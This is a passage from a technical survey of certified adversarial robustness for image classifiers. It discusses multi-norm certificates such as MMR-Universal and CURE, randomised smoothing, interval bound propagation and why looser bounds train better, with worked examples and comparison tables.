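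A certificate is especially useful against a union of perturbation sets, because attacks have more perturbations to search. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* reports that attacks broke 53.0 per cent of CIFAR-10 images for a network trained with MSD, at radii of 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 0.03 for ℓ∞. When Scionis and colleagues later tested an MSD network at an only slightly larger ℓ∞ radius, ℓ∞ attacks alone broke 64.0 per cent.

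### From two balls to a third

Suppose that an MNIST image is safe within an ℓ1 radius of 1 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, and that nothing else is known about the network. The safe ℓ2 radius is then the ℓ2 norm of the shortest perturbation that lies outside both balls. For an image with d pixel values, where neither ball contains the other, Croce and Hein prove that the corresponding ℓp radius is

r_union = (ε∞ᵖ + (ε₁ − ε∞)ᵖ / (d − 1)ᵖ⁻¹)^(1/p).

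With p = 2 and 784 pixels, this gives √(0.1² + 0.9²/783), or about 0.105. The ℓ∞ certificate alone guarantees 0.1, so the ℓ1 certificate adds only about 0.005.

The limiting perturbation changes one pixel by 0.1 and each of the other 783 by about 0.00115. The changes add up to 1, so the perturbation lies on the surface of both balls, and scaling it up slightly puts it outside both. Nearly all of its ℓ2 norm comes from the one pixel, because the squares of the other changes are tiny. In a larger image, the remaining 0.9 can be spread over more pixels and adds even less to the norm, so the safe radius falls towards ε∞.

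On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ1 radius of 2, an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and 3,072 input values, the formula gives about 0.037. Both results are far below the ℓ2 test radii of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10.

### Why an affine function is safe in a larger set

If the network is affine, a perturbation δ changes the margin over a wrong class from m to m + w·δ. The perturbations that keep this margin positive form a half-space. If the half-space contains both balls, it also contains every weighted average of a point in one ball and a point in the other, because the margin at the average is the same weighted average of the two margins. These averages make up the convex hull of the union. The same argument applies to every wrong class, so an affine network that classifies correctly throughout both balls also does so throughout the hull.

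The perturbation that limited the union is such an average. It gives a weight of just under a tenth to a change of 1 in the first pixel, and the remaining weight to a uniform shift of about 0.0013. An affine function that withstands both perturbations must also withstand their average.

The largest ℓp ball inside the convex hull has radius

r_hull = ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

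and α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. For MNIST the ratio is exactly 10, so α is zero and the ℓ2 radius is 1/√10, or about 0.316, three times the radius from the union. For CIFAR-10 it is 2/√255, or about 0.125, which is 3.4 times as large.

The number of pixels doesn't appear in this formula, and the weights of the affine function explain why. By the hyperplane formula, safety in the ℓ1 ball means that no weight exceeds m/ε₁ in size, and safety in the ℓ∞ ball means that the absolute weights add up to at most m/ε∞. The sum of the squared weights is at most the largest weight times the sum of the absolute weights, so

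‖w‖₂² ≤ (m/ε₁)(m/ε∞), and the ℓ2 distance m/‖w‖₂ is at least √(ε₁ε∞).

On MNIST, the affine function most vulnerable under ℓ2 puts the largest permitted weight on ten pixels and none on the others. The best attack changes those ten pixels by 0.1 each, which has an ℓ2 norm of 0.316. A larger image only adds pixels with zero weight. (When ε₁/ε∞ isn't a whole number, as on GTS, the exact radius is slightly above √(ε₁ε∞).)

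The hull's advantage over the union grows with the number of pixels and is greatest when ε₁/ε∞ is about √d. At that ratio, the hull's ℓ2 radius is about 3.8 times the union's for MNIST and 5.3 times for CIFAR-10.

Croce and Hein also used the hull formula in their experiments. They took the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii from earlier work and chose the ℓ1 radius so that the hull would contain an ℓ2 ball slightly larger than the one they tested. On GTS, for example, the ℓ2 ball inside the hull has radius 0.217, and the test radius is 0.2. At these settings, an affine function that resists ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks also resists ℓ2 attacks.

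### The condition for a ReLU network

A ReLU network is affine only within a linear region, so the hull result applies only as far as the region extends. For a correctly classified image x, let ρ₁ be the ℓ1 distance to the nearest hyperplane, whether it is a border of the linear region or a decision hyperplane of the affine function there. Let ρ∞ be the same distance under ℓ∞. The theorem for ReLU networks states that

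the ℓp distance from x to the decision boundary ≥ ρ₁ / (ρ₁/ρ∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q),

with α now the fractional part of ρ₁/ρ∞. No hyperplane crosses the interior of either ball, so both balls lie on the same side of each one, and so does their hull. The network is therefore affine and keeps its decision throughout the hull.

The two-input network from the first section gives a quick check. At (1, 0.5) the nearest hyperplane is 0.5 away under ℓ1 and 0.25 away under ℓ∞, so the theorem guarantees an ℓ2 distance of 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. That is exactly the ℓ2 distance to the border of the linear region, while the decision boundary is 0.5 away. (With only two inputs the hull brings no gain, because the ℓ1 ball of radius 0.5 already contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.25.)

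The theorem applies only if both balls fit inside the linear region. A verifier's proof that both balls are safe isn't enough, because the network may switch between affine functions inside them. In that case the two certificates guarantee only the much smaller union radius. Croce and Hein therefore certified ℓ2 separately in their experiments instead of relying on the theorem.

### The regulariser

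MMR-Universal tries to create the regions that the theorem needs. Write h(d, γ) = max(0, 1 − d/γ) for the penalty on a hyperplane at distance d when the target distance is γ. The regulariser for a training image is

(1/k_B) Σ [λ₁ h(d₁ᴮ, γ₁) + λ∞ h(d∞ᴮ, γ∞)] + (1/(K − 1)) Σ [λ₁ h(d₁ᴰ, γ₁) + λ∞ h(d∞ᴰ, γ∞)].

The first sum runs over the k_B nearest region borders, counted separately in each norm. The second sum runs over the decision hyperplanes for all K − 1 wrong classes. Otherwise the method works like single-norm MMR without adversarial training.

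Croce and Hein chose the weights λ₁ and λ∞ and the target distances γ₁ and γ∞ by grid search for each dataset. The best target distances were usually between one and two times the test radius. The weights (λ₁, λ∞) were (3, 12) for MNIST and GTS, (3, 40) for Fashion-MNIST and (1, 6) for CIFAR-10. During training, k_B fell from 20 to 5 per cent of the hidden units, about twice the share used in single-norm MMR.

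Training for ℓ∞ alone may concentrate weight on a few pixels. The ℓ1 term should counter this because it penalises units that depend heavily on any one pixel.

### What it certifies

Each cell gives clean error, attack bound and certified bound for the union, in per cent. An image counts towards the certified bound if it lacks a certificate in at least one of the three norms. The table includes the two single-norm defences with the lowest certified bounds on at least one dataset.

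| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | GTS | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.85 / 88.5 / 100 | 9.32 / 100 / 100 | 6.77 / 71.5 / 100 | 23.29 / 88.6 / 100 |
| AT, all three | 0.80 / 4.9 / 100 | 14.13 / 29.6 / 100 | 8.80 / 45.2 / 100 | 35.41 / 57.1 / 100 |
| KW, ℓ2 | 1.11 / 10.3 / 100 | 13.08 / 66.7 / 86.8 | 14.35 / 57.6 / 100 | 40.24 / 54.0 / 100 |
| MMR, ℓ2 | 2.57 / 78.6 / 99.9 | 12.85 / 95.8 / 100 | 14.21 / 62.6 / 80.9 | 40.93 / 72.9 / 98.0 |
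| MMR-Universal | 3.04 / 12.4 / 20.8 | 18.57 / 43.5 / 52.9 | 15.98 / 51.6 / 52.4 | 46.96 / 63.8 / 64.6 |

Only MMR-Universal has a useful certified bound on all four datasets. It is provably better than standard training on each of them, and on GTS it is provably better than every other method tested except multi-norm AT. The closest method it beats there, KW trained for ℓ2, fails on at least 52 more of the 1,000 GTS images.

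However, multi-norm AT does better against attacks on all four datasets, by 6.4 to 13.9 points. MMR-Universal could still be more robust, but only if the attacks missed adversarial examples for at least 64 images on the AT network for GTS, and for more on the other three datasets. This can't be ruled out, especially on MNIST, where misleading gradients have hidden weaknesses before. On GTS and CIFAR-10, the difference in clean error is larger than the difference in attack bounds, so MMR-Universal does worse than AT there mainly on unaltered images.

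The ℓ2 results are the best evidence for the geometric idea. MMR-Universal has no ℓ2 term, yet its certified ℓ2 error bounds are lower than those of MMR trained for ℓ2 on three of the four datasets: 10.4 per cent against 14.3 on MNIST, 34.6 against 36.6 on GTS, and 53.6 against 56.3 on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, MMR trained for ℓ2 has the lower bound, at 33.2 per cent against 37.4. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since MMR-Universal also pushes away more hyperplanes per image.

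Adding ℓ1 to the training objective usually weakens the ℓ∞ guarantee. MMR-Universal's certified upper bound on ℓ∞ robust error is 12.4 per cent on MNIST, compared with 6.0 for MMR trained for ℓ∞, and 44.3 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 33.6. The gap is small on CIFAR-10 (63.8 against 61.0), and on GTS MMR-Universal has the lower bound, 47.0 against 49.6.

On MNIST, 84 images have neither a successful attack nor a certificate for every norm, and all of them lack an ℓ1 certificate. The ℓ1 certificates all come from Wong and Kolter's bound, so a better verifier might lower the union bound without changing the network. It could not lower it below 12.4 per cent, the exact error under ℓ∞.

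### Does the penalty need both norms?

Croce and Hein tried two cheaper combinations on MNIST. With MMR for ℓ1 and adversarial training for ℓ∞, the certified bound under ℓ1 was 15.7 per cent, better than MMR-Universal's 20.8, but under ℓ∞ it was 100 per cent. With the norms exchanged, it was 30.2 per cent under ℓ∞ and 100 per cent under ℓ1 and ℓ2. Attacks broke no more than 9.4 per cent of the images in either case, fewer than for MMR-Universal. Adversarial training thus supplied resistance in the second norm, but no certificates. (Croce and Hein may have left out the mixed-integer verifier in this test, which would make the ℓ∞ bounds looser.)

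They also trained MMR-Universal on the larger convolutional network of Wong and colleagues and saw no significant improvement overall. But they certified the larger network with Wong and Kolter's bound alone. On MNIST under ℓ∞, its certified upper bound on error was 48.8 per cent, while attacks succeeded on only 8.8 per cent of images. Under the other two norms they used the same verifier for both networks, and the larger one had clearly lower error bounds, at 11.2 per cent against 20.8 under ℓ1 and 6.9 against 10.4 under ℓ2. On CIFAR-10, the lower bound on error found by attacks across all three norms fell from 63.8 per cent to 57.1 with the larger network. The larger networks may well be more robust than their certified bounds indicate.

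Croce and Hein's comparison omits an obvious rival to MMR. Wong and Kolter's robust loss is defined for every norm, so a trainer could compute it for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and minimise the largest of the three on each image. Croce and Hein tested KW only with one norm at a time, and they leave open whether other provable defences can use their ideas. Their results therefore show that training for one norm is not enough, but they do not show that MMR is the best way to train for several.

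### CURE

CURE, the framework of Jiang and colleagues' paper on multi-norm training, does combine certified losses for different norms, in its case ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Its ℓ2 loss adapts an idea from SABR, an earlier method of certified training for ℓ∞. Enclosing a whole ℓ2 ball in a box and applying interval bound propagation (IBP) would give very loose bounds, because the corners of the box lie far outside the ball. CURE uses a much smaller box:

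1. Search for an adversarial example in an ℓ2 ball slightly smaller than the target one.
2. Put a small ℓ∞ box around that example.
3. Pass the box through the network with interval arithmetic, and train on the worst loss that the resulting bounds allow.

The two-input network illustrates the difference, with box sizes chosen for easy arithmetic. At (1, 0.5), the true worst margin within an ℓ2 radius of 0.4 is 0.2. A box around the whole ball has a half-width of 0.4, and interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on the margin of 0.7 + 0 − 1 = −0.3. If the search covers a radius of 0.3, it finds (0.7, 0.5), where the margin is 0.4. A box of half-width 0.1 around that point gives a bound of 1.0 + 0 − 1 = 0, much closer to the true 0.2. The small box doesn't cover the ball, so its bound doesn't guarantee a margin across the whole ball. The bound is used only for training, and a verifier has to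 certify the finished network.

To combine the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ losses, CURE starts from existing schemes for multi-norm adversarial training, including those of Tramèr and Boneh. Under their maximum strategy, the trainer would compute both certified losses for an image and reduce the larger one.

In the version published in 2026, Jiang and colleagues compare CURE with leading methods of certified training and report union robustness figures of 32.0 per cent on MNIST, 25.8 on CIFAR-10 and 10.6 on TinyImageNet. The abstract presents these as the levels CURE reaches "across different epsilon values". But a single figure for several radii makes more sense as the largest gain over a rival method than as a certified accuracy. The same doubt applies to the CIFAR-10 figures of 6.8 per cent for geometric changes and 16.0 per cent for altered patches, neither of which CURE trains against.

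These figures don't compare CURE and MMR-Universal on equal terms. CURE's union leaves out ℓ1, the norm for which MMR-Universal was hardest to certify on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In one of its CIFAR-10 settings, CURE uses an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A certificate at that radius covers ℓ1 perturbations only up to 0.5, a quarter of Croce and Hein's ℓ1 radius. But CURE's ℓ2 radius in this setting is five times theirs, and its ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is four times theirs. A fair test would use the same network, perturbation balls and verifier for both methods. CURE's description as the first framework for multi-norm certified training is hard to reconcile with MMR-Universal, unless "framework" means a family of methods.

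### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing is another way to certify a network against several norms. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the class that the network predicts most often. If that class wins by a large enough majority, no perturbation within a certain radius can change the outcome. Gaussian noise gives ℓ2 certificates and uniform noise gives ℓ1 certificates. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) trains a network on a mixture of the two, with a penalty that keeps its internal representations similar under each.

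These certificates hold with high probability rather than certainty, because the votes come from a random sample. They also apply to the vote rather than to a single pass through the network, so they aren't directly comparable with those for MMR-Universal or CURE. The only ℓ∞ guarantee is the one implied by the ℓ2 certificate. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 covers ℓ∞ perturbations up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. This is enough for the smaller of the two usual ℓ∞ radii, 2/255, but far short of the larger, 8/255.

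Most certified training still deals with one norm. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which combines IBP with guidance from an adversarially trained network, considers only ℓ∞ and calls this standard in the field.

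## Why do looser bounds train networks that certify better?

The leading methods of certified training against ℓ∞ attacks all use interval bound propagation (IBP), although its bounds are usually much looser than Wong and Kolter's. Looser bounds make a verifier weaker, but networks trained with them often get better results.

### Interval arithmetic, layer by layer

IBP gives each unit a lowest and a highest possible value, and computes these limits for each layer from those of the layer before. If the inputs to a layer with weights W and constants b lie within distances r of their centres μ, its outputs lie within r′ of μ′, where

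μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W| r,

and |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval. The whole calculation takes about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network.

In the two-input network from the first section, at the point (1, 0.5), the input to the first unit ranges over 1.5 ± 2ε and the input to the second over 0.5 ± 2ε. For ε up to 0.25, IBP's lower bound on the margin is therefore

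(1.5 − 2ε) + (0.5 − 2ε) − 1 = 1 − 4ε.

The true worst margin is 1 − 2ε, so the true distance is 0.5. IBP certifies only radii below 0.25, whereas Wong and Kolter's method certifies radii up to about 0.445.

This slack arises because IBP adds the two units' minima as if one perturbation could produce both, although the first unit is lowest when x₂ is low and the second is lowest when x₂ is high. Wong and Kolter's backward pass combines the weights on x₂ before taking a minimum, and they cancel. Unstable ReLUs don't cause the slack, because both units are stable at radii below 0.25.

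IBP training puts these lower bounds into the same robust loss that Wong and Kolter use. Gowal and colleagues' original recipe raises the radius gradually over hundreds of epochs while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the IBP loss (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*).

### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five relaxations: IBP, Wong and Kolter's relaxation, CROWN, and the hybrids hBox and CROWN-IBP. The hBox relaxation treats weighted sums exactly but encloses the output of each unstable ReLU in an interval. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden units and CROWN's backward pass for the class scores.

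The table gives certified accuracy, which is 100 per cent minus the certified bound, for convolutional networks. The radius was 0.3 on the two greyscale datasets and 8/255 on the others. The tightness score summarises how many images each relaxation can certify, over a range of radii, on an MNIST network with standard training. The jumps and sensitivity columns describe the training loss.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Jumps in the loss | Sensitivity | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
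|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | no | low | 86.8 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | yes | low | 83.7 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | yes | high | 75.4 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| Wong and Kolter's | 3.00 | no | high | 69.8 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | yes | high | 70.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

IBP is the loosest relaxation and gives the best result in every column. Jovanović and colleagues also trained fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where a tighter relaxation outperformed IBP only once, when CROWN-IBP reached 41.1 per cent on Fashion-MNIST against 40.4 for IBP.

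They certified each network with the relaxation used to train it, so both the training and the verifier differed between networks. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) instead certified every network with the same complete verifier. With ordinary gradient training of a small network, IBP still had the highest certified accuracy in all four settings.

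Tightness in itself cannot be what does the harm. Suppose that relaxation A is strictly tighter than relaxation B. With the weights that suit B best, A certifies at least as many images as B does, so A's best possible result is at least as good. Since hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, its lower scores suggest that gradient descent fails to find weights that suit it. (The argument doesn't cover Wong and Kolter's relaxation, which is usually tighter than IBP but not always.)

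### Jumps and curves in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues argue that a relaxation used for training must also produce a loss that is continuous in the weights and not too sensitive to them. One of their examples is a network with a single unit and the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where the input x ranges from −1 to 1 and w is the parameter to be trained. For every w between −1 and 1 the true minimum is 1, because the attacker can switch the unit off. The relaxations give these lower bounds:

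- IBP gives 1, which is exact.
- CROWN gives 1 when w is zero or negative, but w when w is positive.
- Wong and Kolter's relaxation gives (1 + w²)/2.

CROWN's bound drops from 1 to almost 0 as w rises past zero, because CROWN switches the lower line under the ReLU from slope 0 to slope 1. The gradient reflects only the bound's local slope, so at w = 0.1 gradient descent would raise w, even though lowering it by 0.1 would lift the bound from 0.1 to 1.

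The bound from hBox jumps when a unit becomes stable. If two units both compute ReLU(x + w) and the network subtracts one from the other, the output is always zero. While the units are unstable, hBox gives a lower bound of −1 − w, which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 the units become stable and the bound jumps to 0.

Wong and Kolter's bound has no jumps, but it curves where the true minimum is flat, and the curvature compounds from layer to layer. To measure this, Jovanović and colleagues moved the first-layer weights by a distance δ along the gradient and wrote the output bounds as ratios of polynomials in δ. The degree of these polynomials is the relaxation's sensitivity. It is 1 for IBP and hBox, so their bounds consist of straight pieces. For Wong and Kolter's relaxation and CROWN, the theoretical worst-case limit is 60,000 in a network with three layers of weights and 100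 units per layer. Higher sensitivity can complicate the loss, which gives gradient descent more places to get stuck.

### Is this a cause or a correlation?

The comparison of five relaxations shows only a correlation, since they differ in several properties at once. The number of unfavourable properties doesn't predict the order. CROWN-IBP has both jumps and high sensitivity, yet it beat Wong and Kolter's relaxation, which has only high sensitivity, on every network tested. The degree of sensitivity may matter, because the worst-case limit for CROWN-IBP in the three-layer example is about 20,100 instead of 60,000.

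Jovanović and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment with other initial weights, optimisers and learning rates, and reached the same conclusions. The ranking is therefore not due to one particular set-up, but the repeat runs don't show what causes it. When they modified the relaxations to improve one property, another often got worse, and no modified version beat IBP.

Their best test of cause and effect was to loosen IBP's bounds deliberately. One version widens every interval by ω at both ends before each ReLU. The others widen it by an amount that varies between 0 and ω and jumps F times per unit of distance. For a given ω, the versions with jumps are all about equally tight, so F changes little except the number of jumps. The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST, averaged over four runs.

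| Version | ω = 0.01 | ω = 1 | ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jumps | 85.4 | 80.0 | 73.4 |
| F = 1 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 78.3 |
| F = 100 | 86.1 | 79.9 | 68.0 |
| F = 1000 | 86.1 | 57.0 | 11.3 |

Many large jumps ruin the training, leaving the network at 11.3 per cent accuracy, which means it has learned nothing. Small jumps are harmless, and the extra tightness more than makes up for a few larger ones. The experiment therefore shows that discontinuity can cause poor results, but its jumps are artificial and it doesn't vary sensitivity.

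Balauca and colleagues instead tried removing the defects to see whether tight relaxations would recover. They replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on them. Averaging turns jumps in the loss into slopes and flattens shallow dips. Their first method estimates the gradient of this average from 256 samples of the weights. The table shows certified accuracy with and without smoothing.

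| Setting | IBP, ordinary | CROWN, ordinary | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

With smoothing, CROWN beats IBP in every row. On MNIST at radius 0.3, CROWN gains 7.6 points, which is strong evidence that the shape of the loss was limiting its results. But smoothing makes IBP worse everywhere, probably because so few samples give a poor estimate of the gradient. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN gets worse too, and it overtakes IBP only because IBP falls further. At both large radii, ordinary IBP training is still best. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii need the stronger constraint that IBP puts on a network, and they acknowledge that the paradox may have other causes.

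The advantage of looser bounds also depends on the network and the radius. On a slightly larger network at a radius of 2/255, Balauca and colleagues certified 53.16 per cent of CIFAR-10 images after ordinary CROWN training and only 45.36 per cent after IBP training. A form of smoothing that needs less computation, averaging the gradients at two nearby sets of weights, raised the CROWN result to 54.91 per cent. Jovanović and colleagues tested only the larger radii, where IBP is strongest.

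### How training tightens the intervals

IBP bounds that are loose on an ordinary network can be tight on a network trained with IBP, because the training changes the weights, which the bounds depend on. In the two-input network, the margin is 2x₁ − 1 while both units are on. This varies by ±2ε within the ball, but IBP allows for ±4ε. The ratio of the actual variation to the variation IBP allows for, 0.5 here, is called propagation tightness, and it has to rise towards 1 for the bounds to become tight.

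If both hidden units instead compute ReLU(x₁), the margin is 2·ReLU(x₁) − 1. The new network gives the same output as the original wherever both original units were active. It has no opposing weights to cancel, so its propagation tightness is 1, and IBP certifies every radius below 0.5.

Mao and colleagues report that earlier work found this effect in practice: IBP training makes the intervals close to the best possible ones, but only by strongly constraining the weights. A network that must avoid cancellation can represent fewer functions, which helps explain its low clean accuracy.

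CTBENCH compared propagation tightness with certified accuracy across training methods. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with lower propagation tightness had higher certified accuracy without exception, and the best networks had tightness values close to zero. At the larger radii, all the networks had much tighter intervals and there was no clear pattern. At small radii, a network therefore does better when training constrains it just enough for a complete verifier to finish the proof, rather than making its intervals as tight as possible.

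### Mixing an attack with a bound

The most successful recent methods constrain the network less than IBP does by also using information from an attack during training. Their training losses are no longer guaranteed to be upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so any proof of robustness has to come from a verifier after training.

SABR, by Müller and colleagues, trains on the IBP loss for a small box around a PGD point. CURE adapts this idea to ℓ2. SABR's box has half-width λε and stays inside the original ball. With λ = 1 the method is ordinary IBP, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, SABR also shrinks the intervals towards zero after every ReLU.

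MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues, computes both losses over the full radius and minimises a weighted average:

α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (adversarial loss).

On the two-input network at radius 0.4, the adversarial loss at the worst point is 0.598, and Wong and Kolter's robust loss is 0.641. Ordinary IBP uses the large box from the CURE example, where the bound on the margin is −0.3, and has a loss of 0.854. SABR with λ = 0.25 uses the small box, where the bound is 0, and has a loss of 0.693. MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 has a loss of 0.624.

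*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduces AD-CERT, which keeps the IBP part of MTL-IBP and changes the adversarial part. It first trains a teacher network of the same design with AT. The student then learns to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered one:

α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · KL(teacher on x ‖ student on x + δ).

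KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. PGD computes the perturbation δ against the student.

The argument for this change is that ordinary adversarial loss keeps falling as the correct class's margin grows, so it has no finite target, whereas the teacher's probabilities provide one. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, the student's scores for these two classes should differ by log 8, or about 2.08. The paper suggests that this makes the loss smoother, but it does not measure smoothness directly.

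The weight α is usually small because the IBP loss is so large. On TinyImageNet, the AD-CERT experiments varied α from 0.05 to 0.0005. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed when the bound had too little influence.

MMR+AT likewise trains on PGD images and adds a term that makes the network easier to certify, with a verifier supplying the proof. But MMR computes its penalty from the affine function at the image, after opposing weights have cancelled, while IBP bounds the outputs over a whole box and penalises reliance on that cancellation. MMR can also handle other norms by using the dual norm, whereas IBP's intervals naturally fit an ℓ∞ ball.

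### Current results on CIFAR-10

The next table gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent. The first six rows come from CTBENCH, where Mao and colleagues trained all the methods on CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network, and tuned each one systematically. TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, and STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small box. The other rows come from the AD-CERT paper, which took the figures for CC-DIST and SortNet from earlier work.

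| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 48.25 | 32.59 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 61.27 | 49.96 | 35.25 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 64.21 | 51.49 | 35.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
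| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network in the table at both radii. At 8/255, however, it is 4.55 points behind SortNet, which isn't a ReLU network. SortNet's design ensures that no output can change by more than the largest change to any pixel value, so a margin above 2ε is enough to certify a prediction.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-DIST, which also learns from an adversarially trained teacher but matches the teacher's internal features instead of its class probabilities. When the AD-CERT team retrained CC-DIST at 2/255 with their own teacher and settings, its certified accuracy was only 59.80 per cent. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

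AD-CERT leads MTL-IBP by only 0.67 points at 2/255 and 0.43 points at 8/255, so the comparison needs caution. In a second set of results in the same paper, AD-CERT scored 65.20 and 35.60 per cent. The verifiers also differed, with α,β-CROWN used for the AD-CERT networks and MN-BaB for those in CTBENCH. For the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, MN-BaB left 3.28 per cent of the images neither certified nor successfully attacked, so a stronger verifier might close the gap without retraining.

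Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best previously published certified accuracy among the IBP-based methods in CTBENCH was 0.47 points above plain IBP's. After Mao and colleagues corrected errors in the handling of batch normalisation and tuned every method, the lead fell to 0.13 points. On MNIST at radius 0.3, it fell from 0.52 to 0.15 points. The lead on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 also fell, from 10.4 to 8.4 points, but remained large, so mixing attacks with bounds clearly helps at small radii.

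At large radii, the methods also fail on mostly the same images. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, each of six methods failed to certify between 605 and 636 of the 10,000 test images, and all six failed on the same 452. If the failures were independent, the six methods would have almost no failures in common.

In their tuning study, Kaulen and colleagues agree that progress at 8/255 has stalled. At 2/255, their tuning raised SABR's clean and certified accuracy by more than a point each over earlier results, which could bring SABR close to AD-CERT. They also found that choosing settings on the test images, a common practice, inflates the scores. Every method did worse when they chose settings on separate images.

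### Where KW and MMR would stand

Neither CTBENCH nor the AD-CERT paper includes KW or MMR in its comparison. Mao and colleagues left out methods not based on IBP because they regard IBP-based ones as consistently better. The closest comparison at 2/255 is between the shared test bed's small CNN, which has about 215,000 weights on CIFAR-10, and the CNN5 that Balauca and colleagues trained, which has about 281,000.

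| Training | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KW | small CNN | 61.1 | 49.8 |
| MMR+AT | small CNN | 64.6 | 45.8 |
| IBP | CNN5 | 54.9 | 45.4 |
| CROWN | CNN5 | 65.4 | 53.2 |
| SABR | CNN5 | 66.7 | 52.1 |
| MTL-IBP | CNN5 | 67.0 | 53.8 |

KW's certified accuracy comes from running the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on the full test set, while the MMR+AT figure covers 1,000 images. The architectures and training schedules also differ, so small gaps mean little. Still, KW has higher certified and clean accuracy than IBP here, and MMR+AT roughly matches IBP in certified accuracy with much higher clean accuracy. The older methods therefore do not look inferior to plain IBP on small networks at the radius used in the shared test bed. MTL-IBP does better than all three.

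IBP requires little computation, which matters on larger networks. Balauca and colleagues could not train CNN7, which has about 17 million weights, with CROWN because it required too much computation. IBP is also clearly more accurate than KW at 8/255. The best single KW network of Wong and colleagues certified 21.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 images with 28.7 per cent clean accuracy, while IBP on CNN7 certified 35.3 per cent with 48.5 per cent clean accuracy.

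## What does each defence cost in clean accuracy?

On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, AT raised the small CNN's clean error by 2.4 percentage points over standard training. MMR raised it by 10.0 points, MMR+AT by 10.8 and KW by 14.3. The table gives the changes for all four datasets, calculated from the clean errors that Croce and colleagues report. In each cell, the first number is for training against ℓ∞ and the second for ℓ2.

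| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | GTS | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | −0.09 / +0.02 | +2.04 / −1.22 | −0.27 / +1.97 | +2.41 / +2.51 |
| KW | +0.35 / +0.26 | +12.23 / +3.76 | +8.45 / +7.55 | +14.28 / +16.93 |
| MMR | +0.74 / +1.72 | +5.02 / +3.53 | +6.20 / +7.44 | +9.98 / +17.61 |
| MMR+AT | +0.28 / +1.27 | +5.00 / +4.10 | +7.77 / +8.57 | +10.75 / +14.44 |

MMR-Universal reduces clean accuracy even more. Compared with the standard networks of Croce and Hein, it raised clean error by 2.2 points on MNIST, 9.3 on Fashion-MNIST, 9.2 on GTS and 23.7 on CIFAR-10. AT against all three norms raised clean error by 12.1 points on CIFAR-10, so protecting this small network against several norms substantially reduces clean accuracy even without certificates.

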